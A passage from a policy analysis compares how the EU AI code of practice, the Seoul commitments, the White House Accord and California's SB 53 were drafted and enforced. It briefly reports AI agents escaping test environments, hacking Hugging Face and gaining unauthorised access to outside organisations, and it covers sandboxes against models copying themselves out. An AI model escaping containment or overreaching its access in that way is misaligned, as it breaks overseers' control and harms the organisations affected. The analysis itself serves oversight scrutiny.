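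SL4 is different. A provider must include "other expected threat actors" in its goal, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. A provider that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights should therefore plan for that. But each provider decides which threats to expect, and nothing commits it to researching defences that don't yet exist. This is a bad omission because such defences could take years to develop, so a provider can't wait until it needs them to start work.

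The range of protected material also narrowed. The second and third drafts covered unreleased "algorithmic insights" as well as weights, and the third added training data and code, but the detailed safeguards in the final text mostly cover the weights. Someone who steals a model's training method may be able to build a similar model, although that would take a lot of computing power. The second draft also required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, whereas the final text calls for outside validation if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

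The security requirements got stricter in one respect. The final text treats AI models themselves as possible insider threats and requires measures such as sandboxes, closed environments that reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

### Risk tiers, forecasts and reviews

Risk tiers are levels of danger that a company defines in advance, so that it knows what to do when a model reaches one. For example, a model might reach a tier when it can guide a person with basic training through making a known biological weapon.

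The first two drafts required a tier at which the risk would be intolerable or unacceptable without proper safeguards. The second also required providers to define their tiers on a common scale where possible, which would have let outsiders compare them. Neither requirement is in the final text. Under that text, a provider must have at least one tier that its model has not reached, and must explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

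This creates a loophole. A company can place its next tier just above its current model and add a higher one when a new model reaches it. It would have to justify each change to the AI Office but would never have to name in advance the point at which it would stop. But the final text does require tiers to be measurable and based mainly on capabilities, and providers must add a safety margin for errors in their tests. The first draft required none of this for its tiers.

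The drafters kept more of the forecasting requirement. Companies must still estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The second draft required estimates for every tier they had not yet reached, with milestones along the way. The final text requires an estimate only for the next step up, but companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. That is probably a fair trade, since a forecast several tiers ahead would be largely guesswork.

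The first draft required companies to review their frameworks yearly, the second every six months, and the final text yearly again. A company must review its framework sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance after a serious incident. The six-month cycle still applies to Model Reports on a company's most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe. The AI Office will therefore get fairly regular updates on these models, but a company can go a year without reviewing its overall approach.

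### Commitments that became stricter

The most important improvement is to the rules on releasing a model. The first draft required companies to have a process for deciding whether to proceed, but it let them set their own conditions for stopping and go ahead anyway after presenting "a cost-benefit analysis". A company could have argued that a model's usefulness outweighed a serious risk to the public. Under the final text, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce them and repeat the assessment, and may have to withdraw the model from the market. The company still judges what is acceptable, so the loose rules on tiers matter a great deal.

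Incident reporting improved as well. The first two drafts repeated the law's "without undue delay". The final text sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
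- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

Companies must keep the records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft. Only the duty to report near misses got weaker. The first draft required companies to report them and the second merely encouraged it, while the final text includes data on near misses as part of a report on an actual incident.

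The chairs noted that respondents had been "positive" about incident reporting and mainly wanted more clarity. So precise numbers were acceptable in the code when few people objected to the duty they applied to.

### Why the chairs simplified the code

The chairs said they had concentrated in the third draft on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the code, and had "sharpened" the reporting commitments in place of the indicators. They didn't say who had asked for the indicators to be removed, or why none was worth keeping.

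The drafters' principles suggest some reasons. They wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, and thought that avoiding unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics" would help. Engineering hours are one such proxy. They also wanted the code to keep up with the technology, and had argued in the second draft that a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or counterproductive. They wanted to let companies do less work if they could achieve the same safety.

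These are good arguments against badly chosen numbers, but they don't explain the other cuts. A promise not to punish whistleblowers won't go out of date, and publishing a report is not a proxy for transparency. The better explanation for those cuts is the reason the chairs gave for easing the publication rules, which was that providers had found them too burdensome. That also fits the chairs' stated wish to make compliance as easy as possible.

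### Too weak or too prescriptive?

In a July 2025 letter, members of the European Parliament objected to late cuts to public transparency and to weaker rules on risk. The drafts support much of this, though not all of the changes were late. The March draft already included the condition that publication be "necessary". The reference to "public understanding" of systemic risks, which had made the public's knowledge an aim in its own right, was removed after March. The missing tier for unacceptable risk supports the members' objection about risk, but the rule on when a company may proceed had become firmer since the first draft.

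Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen did not address these objections in a statement on the day of publication. Virkkunen described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but stakeholders' involvement does not answer a complaint about what the drafters took out.

The trade association CCIA had the opposite complaint, that the final text was still too prescriptive. This has some merit on security, where an appendix specifies a protocol for logging on to office networks and a minimum strength of encryption, though a company may use a different safeguard if it achieves the same objective. The complaint is much weaker for the most important decisions, because each provider still defines its own risk tiers and judges for itself whether a model is safe enough to release.

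## Who decides what the EU code means once it is signed?

The final text relies on words like "acceptable", "state-of-the-art" and "necessary", and someone has to decide what they mean for a particular company and model. Those decisions can matter as much as anything the chairs wrote. They involve far fewer people than the drafting did, and the AI Office and the signatories have most of the influence.

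### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The European Commission's public list later grew to 28 names but has since shrunk to 21. Eight little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, have disappeared from it, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission does not explain the departures. The eight organisations may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have decided that they were not really model providers. All the large developers that signed are still listed.

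Meta refused to sign the code. It complained that the code would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Newswav reported. Companies could refuse to sign throughout the drafting, and Meta was the most prominent one that did. The AI Act still binds Meta. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which it announced on 31 July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Its statement began "xAI supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). A company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's benefits only for that chapter's duties, so xAI must prove in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

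xAI's choice mainly affects rightsholders and downstream firms. The company accepted everything safety organisations had worked for but did not sign the copyright chapter, which news agencies and authors had fought over. The choice is surprising at first sight, because the chapter xAI accepted is by far the longest and most demanding for a developer of advanced models.

### The signatories' own forum

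The AI Office is the code's main interpreter. It supervises the signatories, can publish guidance on the code's concepts, and decides how much time to give signatories to comply. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a signatory that hasn't fully implemented every commitment straight after signing has not necessarily broken the code. The AI Office will treat the company as acting in good faith and help it to comply. This leniency is reasonable for areas like cybersecurity, where improvements can take a long time, but the Commission did not set an end date for it.

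In early 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. Only signatories can join, and most have (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). Members exchange views on how to apply the commitments and can comment on guidance documents, though the AI Office's public consultations continue separately. The taskforce may consult outsiders but does not have to. The AI Office publishes the membership list and high-level summaries of the meetings, leaving out commercial secrets.

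As in the provider workshops of 2024 and 2025, companies meet regularly with the people who decide, while everyone else depends on a summary. This is easier to justify now because the members are the ones who have to carry out the commitments. The AI Office has also promised to publish the summaries.

The members discuss substantive issues as well as paperwork. At their fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' own safety frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses cover cases where a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model and the company wants to go ahead with a more capable one in response. The AI Office told the signatories that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

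This matters because the final code lets a signatory go ahead only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Suppose a company decides its new model would be too dangerous to release. A rival then releases something equally dangerous, and the company argues that its own model would now add little harm. If the AI Office accepts that argument, even rarely, the limit on one company's risk depends partly on how careless its competitors are. The second draft's rule on outside assessment had a similar weakness, which the chairs later removed. The AI Office may have a narrow exception in mind, and it did tell companies to be cautious. But safety organisations would have had plenty to say about this question, and they had no seat in the taskforce.

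### Where outsiders have a seat

Civil society and safety researchers do have places on other bodies, which mostly give advice.

| Body | Who sits on it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission officials | Supervises providers, issues guidance and organises reviews of the code |
| Signatory Taskforce | Signatories that choose to join, with the AI Office in the chair | Discusses how to apply the code and comments on guidance |
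| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks |
| Advisory Forum | Commercial and non-commercial members, including civil society | Advises the Commission and the AI Board |
| AI Board | Member states | Gives an opinion on whether a code is adequate |

The Scientific Panel is probably the most useful of these to safety researchers. It is chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Both have worked on the risks of advanced AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge and Moës at The Future Society. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. Its publications can also affect which risks signatories assess, even if the text of the code stays the same.

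The Advisory Forum is the closest thing to a successor to the drafting plenary, though it advises on the whole AI Act. It first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs to two-year terms. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial members. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office represents the others.

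The second choice gives a formal role in advising the Commission to CDT, which had written the most detailed criticism of the chairs' decision to take discrimination off the mandatory list. But the AI Office brought its own list of subjects on which it wanted advice, and members could discuss either AI companions or AI agents. Neither subject was the code itself, although agents are clearly relevant to it. The Commission can also disagree with the forum's advice.

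### From a commitment to a checklist

A Commission publication of 28 October 2026 shows how much an interpreter can add. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The commitment has three measures:

- Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities, called risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.
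- Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

Someone has to fill each of four roles: supervising how the company handles systemic risk, managing each risk from day to day, supporting and watching those managers, and checking that the whole arrangement works. The wording leaves many practical questions open, such as whether the executive who is keen to launch a model can also vouch for its safety. A company could define the four roles on paper and give them to people who all report to the head of product.

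The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure as a lawyer would interpret a statute, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, then at the purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which means preferring a reading that gives a rule some practical effect. The study then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

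Nineteen months after the chairs dropped the performance indicators, an official publication gave companies a checklist. People who wanted the code to be easier to verify therefore regained a little of what they had lost, without a new round of drafting. A company might reasonably complain that it signed a general commitment, not a checklist.

The complaint would not be very strong, because these are recommendations. A study cannot add to what the signatories promised, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the AI Act requires. But a signatory that ignores the checklist should expect to explain to the AI Office what it did instead.

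Whoever decides which commitment to clarify first also has some influence over which concerns become concrete. The study covers Measure 8.1 in more depth than the measure on risk culture, where the chairs had put the promise to whistleblowers.

### The missing energy data

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the AI Act throughout the legislative process, complained about a case where the code may require less than the law. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development, but the code excuses them in certain circumstances if the data are missing.

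Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reported on 29 July 2025 that Lagodinsky objected to the exemption and wanted the Commission to fix it when assessing the code. Three days later the code passed with the exemption in place. In October he complained to the European Ombudsman that the exemption violated the binding text of the law and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

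Lagodinsky seems to be right about the wording. Annex XI of the Act asks for known or estimated energy consumption, and if the figure is unknown, a provider may base it on the computing resources it used. Lawmakers had therefore already considered missing data and chosen estimates as the solution. In rare cases, a provider may lack enough information even for an estimate, for example because it trained its model on another company's hardware, but the text of a narrow exception would have to specify those cases.

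The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it to match the Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to address the energy question itself and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the code "general validity" throughout the EU, as Lagodinsky had suggested. That last question became moot in July, when the Digital Omnibus abolished the power to grant general validity.

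Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Her encouragement is not binding, and it left the exemption unchanged.

Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a separate study for the Commission on how to measure energy use in training and operation, which may lead to a measurement framework and an energy label. Better methods would leave providers with fewer excuses for missing data. But a member of parliament who knew the law well spent more than a year on the case and got only an encouragement, which shows how hard it is for an outsider to correct even a specific, well-argued mistake once the companies have signed.

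### How the text can change

The Commission's position on the energy data makes the revision procedure more important. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It can also facilitate earlier updates in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. No redraft seems to be under way.

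Any new text would go to the signatories "for their consideration", and the Commission would invite them to sign it. In its published answers, the Commission says the AI Office may propose a "streamlined process" but does not mention a new plenary or a role for the 13 chairs. It also does not say what happens to a company that prefers the old version. A stricter update would therefore give every signatory another chance to refuse, and civil society groups have no promise of even the limited part they had in the first round.

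A harmonised standard could eventually make the code much less important, because providers may rely on a code only until such a standard appears. The people who write standards would then decide much of what the Act's duties mean in practice, and outsiders may find that process even harder to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

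### The first use of enforcement powers

The Commission got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them the same month. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

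By October the Commission was questioning companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The risks that the code required OpenAI to assess included loss of control, which Hugging Face had likened to science fiction during the drafting.

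Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The code has commitments on all three. The question about external evaluation is particularly useful because the answers could show how signatories use the exemptions from it. The AI Office doesn't have to publish those answers, however.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The answer may depend on whether the model involved, or a closely related one, was already on sale in the EU. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which versions are available there.

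The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Signatories promised not to continue developing a model unless they find its risks acceptable, and to guard against their own models as possible insider threats. Those provisions closely fit the case of an agent that breaks out of a test environment. But the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not the code. If a court decided that the Act doesn't cover testing before release, compliance with this part of the code would depend on the companies' goodwill.

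In November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The questions are sensible, but the AI Office has few people to check the answers. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 staff, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

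The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French organisation CeSIA raised the same problem in an open letter to EU leaders that month. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for instance on evaluation results and computing power. They also asked the Commission to follow up its questions with its full range of powers, from testing models itself to imposing fines and removing models from the market. The Future Society, which had signed the 2025 joint letter protesting that the third draft was too weak, asked the Commission in 2026 to enforce the code in full.

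## Do AI codes drafted by other groups contain different promises?

If taking part gave civil society and safety researchers real influence over the EU code, texts written without them should contain different promises. Four other documents allow a rough test. Governments and companies agreed on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024. Chief executives and the Trump administration produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Academics wrote a report for California's governor, published in June 2025, and a state law followed. Microsoft's AI division wrote its own draft code of conduct and opened it for comment in September 2026.

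### What companies and governments agreed in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments at an AI summit. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and others joined later. The governments published the final text without releasing a draft for comment, so there are no public submissions to compare it with.

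Under the commitments, each company sets its own thresholds for "severe risks", at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. Each company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments don't name biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other particular catastrophe.

On paper, this is stricter than the final EU code, which never requires a provider to name in advance the point at which it would stop. The EU drafters seem to have borrowed from Seoul at first. Their initial draft had the same "intolerable" tier and the same test for withholding commercial secrets, but the final text has neither. On these two points, the Seoul text went further than the final EU code, even though outsiders had no visible part in drafting it and hundreds of them commented on the EU code.

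The Seoul promise also constrains a company much less. The company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, and no authority checks those decisions. Meta signed the Seoul promise but refused to sign the EU code.

The commitments are vaguer about the role of outsiders. Companies should consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and should explain how, "if at all", they involve civil society, academics and the public in assessing risks, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so. The text does not mention whistleblowers. Companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several had not published one by then and faced no formal consequence.

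### Who wrote the White House Accord?

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the Accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, combines that account with Politico's. Zuckerberg talked to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, then to Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, about a week after the dinner, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

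All of this comes from anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But two newsrooms reported much the same account, based on up to eight sources between them, so it is probably broadly right.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

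None of these accounts mentions civil society groups or independent safety researchers among the people who saw the draft, and a week is too short for a serious consultation. Someone may still have asked a few of them informally, and the companies employ their own safety researchers. There is no sign of a public draft or any submissions.

That same month, outside advocates asked Trump to publish a different document, the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, said the framework "must be public and should be developed in a transparent manner". Trump did publish the Accord, on social media, on the day he signed it. That would satisfy a similar demand for publication, but by then nobody could change the text.

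### What the Accord asks of companies

The Accord is about a page long, plus signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases it at length. Each company should set up "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
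- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The line about models that hack followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic had reported four cases of models accessing other organisations' systems without permission.

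The Accord, which a company drafted, includes outside assessment. This is surprising because Microsoft and several trade associations had fought a mandatory version in the EU. The Accord also lacks the EU code's exemptions for similar models and failed searches for assessors.

But the auditor's task seems narrower. Under the EU code, outside evaluators test the model and try to defeat its safeguards. Under the Accord, an auditor assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Suppose a company builds a filter to block questions about nerve agents, and the filter blocks every phrasing on the company's list. An auditor could confirm that the filter works as designed without finding out that a chemist can get round it by rewording the question. The wording also allows a conscientious auditor to decide that the filter was intended to stop chemists however they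 phrase the question, and to test for that.

On 3 December, the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force later agreed deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes, quoting Semafor, as "nonbinding". Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

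Four weeks is a short time to hire someone able to audit a frontier developer, though the EU code suggests a search of about the same length. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), a company that misses the American deadline faces no penalty.

The Accord has no reported duty to publish audit results and no reported provisions on whistleblowers. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), reports that the companies will publish a roadmap of technical controls by the end of the year. No other account of the deadlines confirms this, but if it is right, outsiders will at least learn which controls to ask about.

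Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and no report lists anyone else as a participant in those meetings.

### A company that asks for comments

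Microsoft, which had stayed out of the Accord, was already working on its own code. *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Daws, 2026) reported on 14 September that the company's AI division had published a draft and opened a consultation on constraints for training and deploying models.

Anyone can comment on Microsoft's draft before it is final, which makes the process more open than those behind the Seoul commitments or the Accord. But Microsoft wrote the draft, will judge the comments and is the company the code will apply to. Unlike the EU code's chairs, who had to be free of financial interests in what they wrote, Microsoft has a financial interest in the text. It can also later drop any constraint it adds because of the consultation.

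Whether the consultation matters will depend on what Microsoft does with the responses. If it publishes them and explains what it changed, as California's experts partly did, outsiders can check whose suggestions it took.

### California's experts and their public draft

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked three academic leaders for advice on what to do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

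It is advice to lawmakers, not a code, and it takes no position on any particular bill. It warns that without safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, but notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. It recommends a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies disclose more and others can check what they disclose.

A draft went online in March 2025 with a feedback form, and 24 named reviewers also read it. Most were academics, and none listed an AI developer as an affiliation. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions. This was a more even mix than in the EU's consultation, where industry's share was twice that of civil society.

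Bommasani and colleagues summarise the criticisms by topic without saying who made them. Several resemble those raised in Brussels. Some respondents said there were too few qualified evaluators, no agreed standards for their work, and not enough access to models. Some wanted companies to disclose more to officials in confidence and less to the public. Others argued that AI companies had been far more cooperative than the tobacco and oil companies whose history the draft discussed.

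The final version describes the main changes section by section. Some would have pleased companies:

- The authors acknowledged that mandatory disclosure could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
- They put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report, and mentioned the danger of reporting fatigue.

Other changes went the other way:

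- They added references to protecting whistleblowers who are not employees.
- They added new evidence on the risks of frontier models, and paid attention to models that companies use internally before any release.
- They made clear that the legal safe harbours they had in mind were for outside researchers, not for AI companies.

They also strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on the computing power used in training, which respondents had disagreed about.

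It's hard to say how much of this the submissions caused. The authors attribute the revisions to feedback, further review and the rapid pace of change in the field, without separating their effects. They also say they disagree with many of the criticisms. This is still a better record than the Seoul commitments or the Accord left, because readers can see what respondents objected to and what changed afterwards. But it doesn't show who asked for what, so nobody can calculate preference attainment, a measure of how close the final text came to each group's wishes.

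### Which recommendations became law

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It follows much of the advice. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended this mix of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

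Much less of the California report's advice on outside assessment became law. The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the main ways to increase transparency. SB 53 has provisions on whistleblowers and public information, but it doesn't require outside evaluations. A developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits, but the legislature removed that requirement. The law also doesn't give evaluators the safe harbour that the report recommended.

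The law's whistleblower provisions are narrower than the authors' final discussion. They protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so the references to non-employees added after the feedback round did not carry over.

The legislature also chose thresholds that Bommasani and colleagues had doubts about. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They had advised against using training compute alone and against generic tests of a developer's size, because a small company can build a risky model. But they accepted that a revenue test might suit a law meant to spare start-ups, as this one probably was. The law also provides for yearly advice on updating its definitions, which fits their view that no threshold should be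 permanent.

The case that the report influenced SB 53 is weak for whistleblower protections but strong for publication duties. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had put whistleblower protections into it before the draft report appeared. The main publication duties came in July 2025, weeks after the final report, and Wiener presented them as following its advice.

### The promises side by side

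The table gives SB 53 its own column because the California report only makes recommendations. The table leaves out Microsoft's text, which is still a proposal.

| | EU code, 2025 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | California report, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; manipulation | None; companies set thresholds for "severe risks" | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that hack | No fixed list | Help with mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
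| Outside assessment | Default before release, with exemptions | "as appropriate" | Auditor or evaluator checks controls | Recommended, with legal protection for evaluators | Not required; developers disclose any use |
| Publication | Summaries, if "necessary" | Safety framework, with exceptions for secrets | No duty reported | Recommended | Framework and model reports, with redactions |
| Whistleblowers | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture | Nothing | Nothing reported | Protection recommended | Retaliation against certain employees banned |
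| Consequences of breach | Fines for breaking the AI Act, not the code | None | None | Not applicable | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

All three of the finished texts that name specific risks include cyberattacks and weapons, and Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted one of those texts in about a week. Safety organisations had pressed for the EU code to cover both risks. But if companies will include these risks voluntarily, their presence in the EU code is poor evidence that pressure from safety organisations put them there.

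Whistleblower protection fits the participation theory better. The two texts that companies negotiated with governments omit it, while the California report, which academics wrote after public comment, recommends it. The EU code falls in between, with a promise that the chairs weakened during drafting. However, a voluntary text can only offer the employer's word, so its drafters may have thought the subject belonged in a statute such as SB 53, which can give employees a right they can enforce in court.

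Outside assessment doesn't fit the theory. The Accord had the most closed drafting of the five, but it includes an auditor with no listed exemptions. California had a public draft, an even mix of respondents, and experts who favoured outside evaluation, but its law doesn't require any. These two cases show that closed drafting doesn't rule out a promise of outside assessment and that an open process doesn't guarantee a legal requirement for it.

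### Why the drafters are only one of the differences

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of participation, because too much else varies. For example, only the EU code asks companies to consider discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights, and it is also the only one of these texts that rights organisations had a formal place in drafting throughout. But the AI Act itself lists fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, so thirteen chairs working alone would also have had to deal with the subject.

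Legal backing also affects what drafters are willing to write. A company can accept an "intolerable" threshold in Seoul, or an auditor without exemptions in Washington, knowing that no regulator will enforce either. The same commitment would shape what the AI Office expects from the company if it were in the EU code, and could lead to a penalty if it were in SB 53, so a loose rule backed by a fine may restrain a developer more than a strict voluntary one.

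A code's contents also depend on when it was written. When the Seoul text was written in May 2024, a frontier model breaking into other companies' systems was a hypothetical danger, but by September 2026 it had happened more than once. If the same governments and companies wrote the text again now, they would probably mention it. The country matters as well, because free-speech law gives American drafters a reason to be cautious about compulsory disclosure that European drafters don't have.

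The texts aren't independent either. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also a vice-chair of the EU code's working group on transparency and copyright. Two of the report's reviewers, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped write the EU code's safety chapter. Agreement between the two documents may therefore reflect the views of a small group of experts, regardless of what the hundreds of other participants said.

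The five texts differ in at least five ways, so no method of comparison can separate the causes. Successive versions of one text are better evidence, because the country and the law stay the same and less time passes between them. California published two versions and the EU four. Only the final texts of the Seoul commitments and the Accord are public, so outsiders can't tell what earlier drafts promised or who asked for changes.

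## What does rule-making for the internet show about who prevails?

Most AI codes are too new to judge by their results, but rules for the internet have a longer history. Companies, advocates and officials spent years negotiating over online tracking, facial recognition, copy protection and disinformation. In each case, one can now compare what the weaker side asked for with the text and with what companies did afterwards.

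| Case | Who wrote the text | How they decided | What the weaker side wanted | What the text said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track, 2011–2019 | Advertisers, browser makers, privacy advocates and academics | Consensus, though the chairs could overrule objections | Less collection of browsing data | Strict limits, which too few companies adopted |
| US facial recognition talks, 2014–2016 | Trade associations, with privacy groups until June 2015 | Consensus among those taking part | Consent before a company identifies someone | Companies are "encouraged" to consider various factors |
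| Copy-protected video on the web, 2017 | Members of a web standards body | Consensus first, then a members' vote | Legal protection for security researchers | No such protection |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Online platforms and the advertising industry | Agreement among the companies | Clear commitments with measurable goals | General commitments |

### Do Not Track

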